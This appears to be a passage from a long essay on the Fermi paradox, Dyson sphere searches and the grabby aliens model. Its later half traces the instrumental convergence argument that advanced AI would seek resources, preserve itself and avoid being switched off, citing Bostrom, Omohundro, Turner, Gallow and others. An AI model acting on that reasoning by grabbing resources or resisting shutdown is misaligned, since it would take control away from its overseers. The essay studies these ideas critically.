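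Hanson therefore looked for other ways to test his frontier model. One prediction is a "wall" of fresh activity at some distance from us, where the wave is now. If a wave advancing at 0.44 of light speed, as in the worked example, passed the Sun 100,000 years ago, its front would now be 44,000 light years away. We would see it as it was about 31,000 years ago, when it was roughly 31,000 light years from us. Within about 250,000 years of passing the Sun, the wave would have reached the far edge of the Milky Way and we would have seen it arrive.

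A quarter of a million years is a tiny part of the galaxy's history. If waves cannot jump between galaxies, we would be lucky to see one in progress here, so the lack of a visible wall in the Milky Way is weak evidence. If they can jump, the wall should be somewhere among other galaxies, and how easily we could see it depends on how much radiation the colonists give off as they work.

His second prediction is that any material that supports growth above the racers' minimum rate should now be scarcer than natural processes alone would have left it. To test this, engineers could work out how fast the best machines would grow on each kind of material, and astronomers could work out how much of each should have formed naturally. Asteroids offer a rough test. Tipler and Ellery both regard them as excellent raw material for self-copying machines, and Ellery cites dusty discs around 10 to 30 per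 cent of ordinary stars as a sign that asteroid belts are common. That abundance counts against a past wave if asteroids support the fastest growth, but it shows little if comets or something else would be better.

The third prediction is that racers would leave debris: abandoned mines and launchers, crashed seeds, and engine exhaust. They have no reason to clean up, but they might recycle valuable equipment before leaving. Astronomers could not check any of these predictions numerically without knowing much more about the colonists' technology.

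The amount of unused starlight seemed to need explaining. Hanson cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars by the astronomers Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura, which found that local matter near 300 kelvin intercepted less than one per cent of each star's light. Finding no exceptions among 230 stars is reasonable evidence that fewer than about 1.3 per cent of such stars have a collector that intercepts more than this. But one per cent of the Sun's output is about 200 billion times the power that humanity uses, so the survey could miss a civilization that was enormous by our standards. It would almost certainly also miss a racer that stayed for 27 years.

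### Looking for waste heat

Later surveys covered far more stars and galaxies. Most looked for the heat that a civilization must give off after using starlight. A shell at 300 kelvin shines most brightly in the infrared, at about ten micrometres, where an ordinary star is faint.

The largest search for whole galaxies of this kind used WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky in the infrared. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough for the figure to exceed 50 per cent. Dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow, and probably does in most of these 50. That year Erik Zackrisson and colleagues looked for galaxies too dim for their rotation speed, as a galaxy full of enclosed stars would be. They examined 1,359 spiral and other disc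 galaxies and concluded that at most three per cent, and probably at most 0.3 per cent, could be of this type.

These results are hard to reconcile with the locusts of Tipler's account, unless such expansions are rare. They are much weaker evidence against civilizations that make moderate use of starlight, because one that had settled every star in its galaxy but collected a tenth of the light would not stand out from natural variation.

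Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University, looked for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) narrowed about five million stars within 1,000 light years to seven candidates. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and all emitted more infrared light than expected. Partial spheres that captured between 7 and 17 per cent of the starlight would explain the excess.

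Dust was the obvious natural explanation, but usually only young stars have so much of it. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven candidates and three similar stars. All ten appeared to be normal, mature red dwarfs, and the five with spectra showed no clear signs of youth. This made dust less likely without making Dyson spheres more likely, because the infrared light might come from something behind the star. WISE blurs together objects several arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it could not distinguish a background source from the star itself.

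The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the candidates, D and E, in the summer of 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the galaxy supplied about 98 per cent of the light from candidate D and 90 per cent from E. Where the astronomers could separate the star's light from the galaxy's, the star had no excess infrared light. A Dyson sphere of the right temperature would have been within about one astronomical unit of its star, too close to appear as a separate object.

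Five of the original candidates remain, but they will probably be ruled out too. Astronomers had already found radio emission near several of them, which is rare for red dwarfs and common for certain galaxies. They chose D and E partly because these had no such emission, yet both turned out to be chance alignments. Position measurements also suggest that in most of the seven, the infrared light comes from slightly to one side of the star. According to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), the astronomer Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that very red, dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven.

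Even if all seven candidates found among five million stars are false alarms, at least one star in a million could still have a Dyson sphere. The search discards stars that look young or dusty, and might discard real spheres with them. It also favours warm spheres. Colder shells can erase more bits with the same starlight, but they would be harder to find because a shell at 30 kelvin shines most brightly near 97 micrometres, far beyond WISE's longest band at 22 micrometres. These surveys might therefore be most likely to miss the most efficient builders.

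### Grabby aliens and our early date

People can look at the sky only from places that nobody else has taken over. In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors built this selection effect into a model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They describe what Hanson calls "grabby" aliens, civilizations that expand steadily, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

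The model starts from a puzzle: humanity seems to have arrived remarkably early. If life must pass n hard steps, the chance of success on a planet by time t rises roughly as tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and his co-authors calculated that over 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years.

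Their explanation is that there is a deadline. Grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, and nobody new can appear after that, so everyone who arises independently must do so early. The model has three parameters, each fitted to an observation:

| Parameter | What they used to estimate it |
|---|---|
| How steeply the rate of new grabby civilizations rises with time | The number of hard steps in Earth's history |
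| How common they are overall | Humanity's date, treated as typical of the dates when such civilizations begin |
| How fast they expand | The lack of visibly altered regions in our sky |

The last estimate depends on how long we would see an expansion before it reached us. If colonists set out from a place one billion light years away at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, we would see their territory growing for a billion years before they arrived. At 90 per cent of light speed, we would have about 111 million years of warning, and at 99 per cent only ten million. If grabby civilizations were common and slow, someone at our stage would probably see one. An empty sky therefore suggests that they are either rare or fast. In the model, they must be common enough to set a deadline, which implies that they are fast.

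If the fitted values are right, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

The physicist S. Jay Olson had worked on the same geometry in *Homogeneous Cosmology with Aggressively Expanding Civilizations* (2014). He treated the civilizations like bubbles in boiling water, which appear at random and grow until they meet. He tried a wide range of assumptions about how often they appear instead of fitting the rate to the date when humanity appeared. He also let them differ in speed and in how much they consumed, and calculated that they could change the expansion of the universe if they turned enough matter into radiation.

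The main criticism of the grabby model is that it infers a great deal from a single date. It estimates how common grabby civilizations are by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for them to originate, though we have not become grabby and may never do so. Our early appearance may also have a simpler explanation. If planets around small stars lose their air or never become suitable for complex life, far fewer civilizations will arise in the distant future, and there is less need for a deadline on when civilizations can appear to explain why we are here now.

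Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright questioned the hard steps in 2025. They argued that complex life may have appeared on Earth roughly when the environment first allowed it, for instance once there was enough oxygen. Each step would then be fairly likely on a planet with a similar history, and the intervals between steps would depend on geology rather than luck. Hanson had noticed in 1998 that the earliest large complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen built up, and concluded that there was probably no hard step then. If most of the other proposed steps were not hard either, the chance of advanced life rises less steeply with time and our early date is less surprising.

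The model assumes that some advanced minds expand, so it does not show that they do. It also provides little information about how many do. Hanson and his co-authors allowed for quiet civilizations that never become grabby, and found that these could greatly outnumber the others. But for even one other quiet civilization ever to have been active in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations could go on to become grabby.

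### What silence rules out

Suppose a star has a chance o of producing a technological civilization, a civilization has a chance s of surviving long enough to launch probes, and a survivor has a chance e of expanding in a way we could see. Among N stars whose colonists would have had time to become visible to us, the average number of expansions is

N × o × s × e

An empty sky is evidence that this product is not much greater than one. It doesn't reveal the separate chances. With N set at Hanson's 10²¹ stars, quite different worlds would look the same:

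| Explanation | o | s | e | Average number of expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare origins | 10⁻²¹ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Early failure | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Restraint | 10⁻⁹ | 1/2 | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 |

These figures are only illustrations. In the first world, half of all surviving civilizations expand, and in the third only one in a trillion does. Someone who sees an empty sky cannot tell which of these worlds they live in, so the empty sky is poor evidence about what advanced minds usually want. It is strong evidence against a world in which civilizations are common, durable and eager to rebuild whatever they reach.

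Some of the explanations are easier to believe than others. Failure would have to be extremely reliable, and it would have to come before the first successful launch because, as Ellery points out, self-copying probes carry on after their makers have died. Restraint with only one exception in a trillion is hard to imagine if civilizations decide independently. It would be less strange if they had a common reason, such as dust making long voyages impossible, but then they would have no choice about staying home. In the last row, restraint has to hold only 999 times in 1,000, so a modest cause might be enough.

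Given the silence, evidence about one of the chances changes our estimates of the others. In 1998, when scientists were debating possible fossils in a meteorite from Mars, Hanson wrote that finding life with a separate origin on Mars would be bad news. It would suggest that simple life starts easily, so more of the filter would have to lie in later steps, perhaps including some we have yet to face. He feared disaster because he thought restraint was an unlikely explanation for the silence. A reader who finds restraint more plausible could see the same discovery as a sign that civilizations often survive and choose not to expand into space.

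## From expanding civilizations to the goals of any advanced mind

Whether Hanson was right to think restraint unlikely depends on why an advanced mind would expand. People in and around the Extropian circle gave four reasons. All four would lead to machinery spreading from star to star, so readers can easily confuse support for one with support for another.

### Four arguments for taking everything

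The selection argument comes from Hanson's model of the frontier:

1. Many groups are able to colonize space, and they differ in how fast they spread.
2. Nobody can hold back the fast ones.
3. Colonies inherit their founders' habits.
4. After many generations, therefore, the colonists at the frontier are those that spread fastest.

The rivalry argument is Moravec's:

1. An agent wants to survive, or to keep something it has.
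2. Its neighbours are growing stronger and can take what a weaker agent holds.
3. More matter and energy would make the agent stronger.
4. It therefore has reason to gather them as fast as its neighbours do.

The value argument lies behind Bradbury's plans for the planets and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste":

1. More computation, or more of the lives that computers could run, is always better.
2. More matter and energy allow more computation.
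3. The agent cares about making things better in this sense.
4. It therefore has reason to use all the matter and energy it can reach.

AI safety researchers mostly rely on the instrumental argument:

1. An agent has some final goal, whatever that goal is.
2. More matter and energy would help it to achieve the goal, or make success more certain.
3. This help is worth more to the agent than the cost of getting it.
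4. It therefore has reason to get more, and to go on for as long as this remains true.

The selection argument predicts who will be at the frontier, but unlike the other three, it doesn't give an agent a reason to go there. Of those three, the rivalry argument applies only to agents with neighbours and the value argument only to agents that want growth, so only the instrumental argument applies to a single mind that has no rivals and no interest in growth. Its defenders add that for most final goals, the benefits of acquiring more resources outweigh the drawbacks. They therefore extend the argument from one agent to a prediction about nearly all agents.

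### Four test cases

The arguments come apart when applied to the same cases:

| Case | Selection | Rivalry | Value | Instrumental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone machine with a small, finite goal | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies if extra resources cost it nothing |
| A singleton | Does not apply while it holds together | Applies only if it fears aliens | Applies only if it wants more computation | Applies for most goals if expansion is cheap |
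| A population of copies with fixed values | Does not apply, because the copies do not differ | Applies if each copy wants things for itself | Applies to all of them or none | Applies as it would to one of them |
| A contented civilization beside an expansionist neighbour | Predicts that the neighbour will hold the frontier | Applies if the neighbour can attack | Does not apply | Applies mainly to defence |

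In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that even a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might have a use for a second planet. After making them, it could still be slightly unsure that there were 32, or that they all met the specification. Each recount, especially with better instruments, would make success a little more probable. If the machine had nothing better to do, it would keep counting and gathering resources for further counts.

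How many times a machine recounts depends heavily on what it gives up for each count. Suppose that after the first count the chance of a mistake is one in a million, and each further count removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. A machine that gives up nothing by counting never stops. If each count uses resources worth a billionth of the value it places on success, it stops after three more. A machine that only needs to be 99.9 per cent sure would not recount at all.

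A designer might therefore slightly penalize the machine for using resources. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) considered goals with limits of this sort, but thought there would always be some pressure on machines to increase their resources if they could. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible as an exception to the usual pattern. However, "use" is hard to define. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) suggested that a machine forbidden to modify itself might build other machines to do what it could not, so a limit on resources would have to cover those machines too.

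A deadline is a more reliable limit. If a machine's goal covers only the next year, nothing more than half a light year away can help it, because a signal could not get there and back in time. The machine could still use the planets, but no star other than the Sun.

A singleton has no rivals, so Bostrom could not use competition to explain why it would expand. He observed that people accumulate far more than they need partly to gain status, friends and mates. But he called it "entirely unwarranted" to expect a mind without a society to stop at some modest level, perhaps enough to run itself and a pleasant virtual world. Advanced technology could turn almost any matter into something useful, such as computers, living things or defences, and self-copying probes would let the singleton gather that matter with very little effort. Even a singleton that cared only about its home planet could use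 other stars to work out better plans for the planet and to protect it more thoroughly.

Bostrom also considered an agent that discounts future gains. He argued that discounting would not end the expansion, because it reduces the present value of the resources used to launch a probe in 100 million years as much as it reduces the value of what the probe will find. This is right if matter is useful wherever it is, because the wait between launching a probe and using the next star then stays about the same however far the frontier has moved.

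But an agent that cares only about its home planet has to bring the benefits home, which takes longer from farther away. At a discount rate of one per cent a year, the answer to a calculation done 1,000 light years away must be worth about 21,000 times the resources used to produce it. At 5,000 light years the figure is 4 × 10²¹. Such an agent might well stop expanding before it reached most of the galaxy.

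A singleton might also fear its own colonies. Bostrom listed several reasons a singleton might decline to develop a technology. One was that a world government unsure of its stability may not want anything that makes rebellion easier. Probes that establish settlements thousands of light years away seem a clear example of such a technology. Most singletons therefore have an instrumental reason to expand, but some would have a stronger reason not to.

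If copies have identical values that never change, only luck determines which of them spread. They can still compete if each copy's goal refers to itself. A thousand copies that each want to win as many chess games as possible are opponents, even though their programs are identical, but they would be on the same side if they wanted as many games as possible to be won by anyone.

Copies that share a goal may cooperate to an extreme degree. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the less capable of two AIs with the same goals might destroy itself to leave everything to the other. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expected that copies would usually still preserve themselves, because each can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of another's. Fixed values would remove this doubt only if the copies could check that the values were fixed.

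In the last case, the selection argument predicts that the expansionist neighbour will take the empty stars, which may not bother a contented civilization. The rivalry argument gives it a reason to grow only if the neighbour can also take its home. Suppose it has settled every star within 10 light years of its home, and the neighbour has settled every star within 100 light years of its own. The neighbour then has about 1,000 times as many stars. If defending is a hundred times easier than attacking, the contented civilization still needs ten times its present territory to be safe, and more whenever the neighbour grows. From a distance it would look like a civilization that valued growth for its own sake, but it would stop growing if the neighbour did.

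Omohundro suggested a defence called energy encryption, which would not require growth. A weak agent stores its energy in a scrambled form that only it can unscramble, and throws away the key if anyone conquers it. A stronger agent would then gain more by trading than by attacking. This protects stored energy, but an attacker could still take the weaker agent's matter and collect its star's future energy output.

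### From "Existential Risks" to "The Superintelligent Will"

The instrumental argument was in print before Omohundro took it up. In "Existential Risks" (2002), Bostrom imagined people telling a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It has no competitors and doesn't value computation for its own sake. A year earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had described a similar catastrophe in which a machine turns the solar system into computronium to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

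In a separate part of "Existential Risks", on how a successful civilization might gradually lose what it values, Bostrom cited Hanson's model and warned that a race to colonize could burn up the cosmic commons. He therefore used the selection argument for the colonization race, which requires many colonists and a great deal of time, and the instrumental argument for the machine that dismantles the solar system because it was given one badly chosen goal. The paper's references also include Moravec.

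Omohundro (2007) generalized the example of the single machine. *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings the next year, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's argument starts with self-improvement. A machine that gets better at pursuing its goal benefits for the rest of its existence, so nearly any capable machine will have reason to redesign itself. In doing so, it will get rid of habits that waste resources. He gave the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives in circles and is never better off. A theorem that grew out of von Neumann's work on economics implies that an agent without any such weakness acts as if it were maximizing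 expected utility, the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Everything such an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Having more of these helps with almost any goal, so the agent will try to get them. Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot, which in *Rational agents have universal drives* breaks into computers and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. In his Summit talk, the robot wants to build a spaceship because most resources are in space. He added that this applies especially to machines that plan for the very long term.

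The example makes the conclusion look more general than it is. The robot wants to win as many games as possible, so it can never win enough. The theorem also measures an agent's mistakes by the resources they waste, which matters only if the agent still has a use for those resources. Once a machine had made its 32 paperclips and was sure of the count, it could drive around San Francisco Bay forever and lose nothing it cared about. Bostrom made the related criticism that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, it may save effort by leaving the inconsistencies alone.

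Bostrom's 2012 paper put the argument in the form that most later writers discuss, which combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed resource acquisition among these instrumental goals, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving one's technology.

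Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The difference matters for predicting behavior, because an agent with only an instrumental reason to do something stops as soon as that reason disappears.

Bostrom also limited his claim about resources. Gathering more may not be worth the effort for agents that can't expand easily or can't turn ordinary matter into useful equipment. The same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors, since a late starter could find everything within reach already taken. In Moravec's account, competition forces minds to grow, but Bostrom treated it as a complication that may give them less reason to try. Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how an agent should act if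 it was unsure whether it had powerful rivals.

### What the documents show about influence

The reference list of *The Superintelligent Will* includes neither Hanson nor Moravec. The only Extropian publication it lists is a 1997 article by Alexander Chislenko in *Extropy Online*, the internet successor to the magazine *Extropy*. Bostrom cited the article in a passage about software minds that swap memories and skills until they resemble a "functional soup". The passage does not concern resources.

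For the instrumental argument he credited Omohundro, whose two papers he called pioneering. Omohundro in turn credited the theory of rational choice to von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and to later writers who extended it. This documented line of influence runs through economics, not through accounts of a galactic frontier. Economists commonly assume that people prefer more of a good to less, so Omohundro could have concluded that advanced minds would want more resources without reading about space colonization.

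The evidence that the Extropian circle influenced Bostrom is better for the other two arguments, the selection argument and the value argument. On selection, "Existential Risks" and "What is a Singleton?" both cite Hanson's model. On value, "Astronomical Waste" takes its figure for the computing power of a star from Bradbury. *The Superintelligent Will* cites "What is a Singleton?", but only to explain the term, so its connection to Hanson is indirect and it takes little of his reasoning.

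Drexler's work also influenced Omohundro's technical assumptions. In November 2007 Omohundro (2007) led a discussion for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, and took his numbers from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. He described a tabletop factory weighing about a kilogram that could copy itself in an hour. It could also build a computer from ten billion tiny processors that ran on about a kilowatt and would fit into a cubic millimetre, or something nearer the size of a sugar cube to keep it cool. Omohundro thought this computer would be more powerful than all the computers then in the world. His own theory explained why a machine that could do this much with a little matter would still seek more.

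Personal connections between these writers are weaker evidence of influence than citations. In 1998 Hanson thanked Chislenko for comments, along with Bostrom, Sandberg and other list members. He also thanked the programmers Nick Szabo and Perry Metzger, who were regulars in the same discussions, and Tipler and Newman, two of the people whose disagreement about aliens he was trying to settle. In 2012 Bostrom thanked Sandberg and Armstrong for their comments on *The Superintelligent Will*. Omohundro spoke after Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit. In his talk the following March, he credited one of the exceptions to his theory to Carl Shulman, who later imagined the Locusts and the Eudaimonians.

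These acknowledgements show that Bostrom knew the frontier model before he wrote about superintelligence, and that many of the same people read both kinds of work. They can't show who persuaded whom, since people may comment on a paper because they think it is wrong.

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) still has some striking similarities to the earlier futurist writing, but without a citation they are weak evidence of borrowing. Omohundro wrote that the drive to acquire resources "promotes rapid physical expansion and imperialism". Earlier, More had worried that "expansion" might sound imperialist to outsiders. Omohundro also predicted reversible computing, atomically precise machinery and a shift from physical things to virtual ones, much as Bradbury and Moravec had. But Drexler and the physicists of computing had written about the first two, and anyone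 who thinks hard about efficient computers might arrive at all three.

### Why the argument came to seem obvious

The earlier writers could still have made the instrumental argument more persuasive without directly supplying any of its premises. To accept the argument, a reader has to believe that more matter would help achieve nearly every goal. This sounds false in an ordinary setting, where a mathematician, for example, has no use for the matter in Saturn.

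Computronium gives the mathematician a use for Saturn, because matter that can be turned into computing hardware can help with any problem that takes thought. In the abstract of "The Age of Robots", Moravec predicted that machines would go on until they had converted coarse physical nature into "fine-grained purposeful thought". Omohundro expected machines to make every atom and every joule count towards their goals. Moravec thought this would happen through competition, while Omohundro thought it followed from having a goal. But a reader who already had Moravec's picture in mind would need little persuading that Omohundro's machine could use an asteroid.

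Expansion also seemed to require few resources, since a single self-copying probe could spread through a galaxy. Even a tiny benefit could then justify launching one. More's principles set no point at which anyone would have enough. He was writing about what people should want, but someone used to thinking of growth as endless may not notice that an argument about machines also needs a reason for them never to stop.

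That reason is not always strong. Suppose a machine looks for a proof by trying every possibility, and each extra step doubles the work. The solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, ten times Moravec's estimate and roughly 2 × 10³¹ times as many as a kilogram of carbon. In the same time, a computer made from all of them could search for proofs about 100 steps longer than a one-kilogram computer could. Adding 10²² more solar systems, which would take most of the matter in the reachable universe, would gain it only another 73 steps.

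This shows that a machine can have a use for every atom without having a strong reason to take every atom. It doesn't refute the instrumental argument, because 73 steps may be exactly what a proof needs, and a small gain is enough if the drawbacks are even smaller. Other goals don't have these diminishing returns. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible gets twice as many from twice the steel, which may be why the paperclip maximizer became the favourite example.

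### Does resource-seeking follow from goals alone?

Bostrom claimed that resources help with a "wide range" of final goals. Recent writers have tried to say how wide, in some cases by imagining that an agent's goals are chosen at random and asking what most such agents would do. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome while another leaves three others open, and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four. There is a 75 per cent chance that its favourite is among the three. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many idealised environments, the best plan for most goals keeps more options open. An agent that lets someone switch it off has hardly any options left. These results are probably the strongest formal support for the view that agents seek power by default.

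The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considered an agent with randomly chosen desires, but was much less alarmed by the result. Gallow did find that such an agent, if rational, is more likely than chance would suggest to preserve its present desires and to choose actions that leave it more choices later or leave less to luck.

The preference about luck is the least intuitive. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions, two with a certain outcome and one with two possible outcomes decided by a coin toss. How much the agent likes each outcome is drawn at random from a bell curve. The coin toss averages two outcomes, so it is seldom very good or very bad, and an action has to be very good to beat two others. The coin toss is the best action about 30 per cent of the time, while each of the certain outcomes is best about 35 per cent of the time.

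Gallow found no similar bias towards acquiring resources. In an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow concluded that we should not give better than even odds that such an agent would choose to promote its own survival, intelligence, technology or resources. On this view, most of Bostrom's list is mistaken as a list of defaults, and the rest only weakly supports the fear that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

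A natural objection is that a model of one isolated choice can't test whether resources are useful, because people want things like money or fuel for what they can do with them later, and the model has no later stage. Gallow's results on sequences of choices partly answer this objection, because they include later choices and the agent tends to keep its options open. Whether the agent also tends to take resources then depends largely on whether doing so keeps its options open.

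Controlling more matter often gives an agent more options. An agent that controls Jupiter can build things that an agent without Jupiter can't, and can also leave the planet as it is. Dismantling Jupiter, however, can remove options. As Atkins told Bradbury, someone who has taken a moon apart may not be able to put it back together, so an agent that converts everything into computronium gives up every future that includes the original planets. A bias towards keeping options open is therefore a better argument for guarding matter than for using it. A lone agent has less need to guard matter, but it can't wait forever to use it, because stars burn their fuel and distant galaxies move out of reach.

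The result also depends on what the random goals are about. Extra matter nearly always helps if the goals concern only what the agent ends up owning or building. But if they concern the whole history of the universe, some will forbid touching Jupiter, and mathematics alone doesn't determine how much weight those goals should get. People train machines for particular purposes, so results about random goals are most useful to someone who knows almost nothing about a machine's goals.

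The philosopher Christian Tarsney took up the dispute in "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" (2025), which is about power in general. He concluded that the claim that power is useful for most final goals has some truth but may not help much with prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which option gives it more power. For example, a machine choosing between a fleet of rockets and a bank of computers gains more power from the rockets if it wants to explore, and from the computers if it wants to prove theorems.

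Tarsney made an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent can get both the rockets and the computers, so we don't need to know which it would prefer. Bostrom's argument is also strongest in a similar case, a superintelligent singleton with cheap probes and no opposition. Gallow's scepticism is more persuasive for ordinary agents that face many limited choices, each of which helps with some goals and hinders others. The prediction is therefore least reliable for a mind that has rivals of similar power, the situation Moravec and Hanson mostly wrote about.

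Drexler (2025) questions whether machines need to have wants at all. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* begins with the fact that every intelligence we have known arose through biological evolution, which has shaped our intuitions about what intelligence is like. If those intuitions are why we expect machines to be acquisitive, they are a poor guide to machines that did not evolve. This does not affect Bostrom's instrumental argument about an agent that already has a final goal, because he did not assume evolved desires. But his argument does not apply to a system that has no lasting goal of its own.

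In November 2025 Keith Henson, whose plan to turn Jupiter into copies of himself had amused Extropians in the 1990s, forwarded Drexler's essay to their present-day chat list. He said he had given the AI in his story "The Clinic Seed" a few human motives, mainly a wish for the good opinion of humans and other AIs, and asked whether anyone could see how that might go wrong. Bostrom's argument suggests it might go wrong if the AI wanted as much good opinion as possible, because it could always use more matter to build more admirers.
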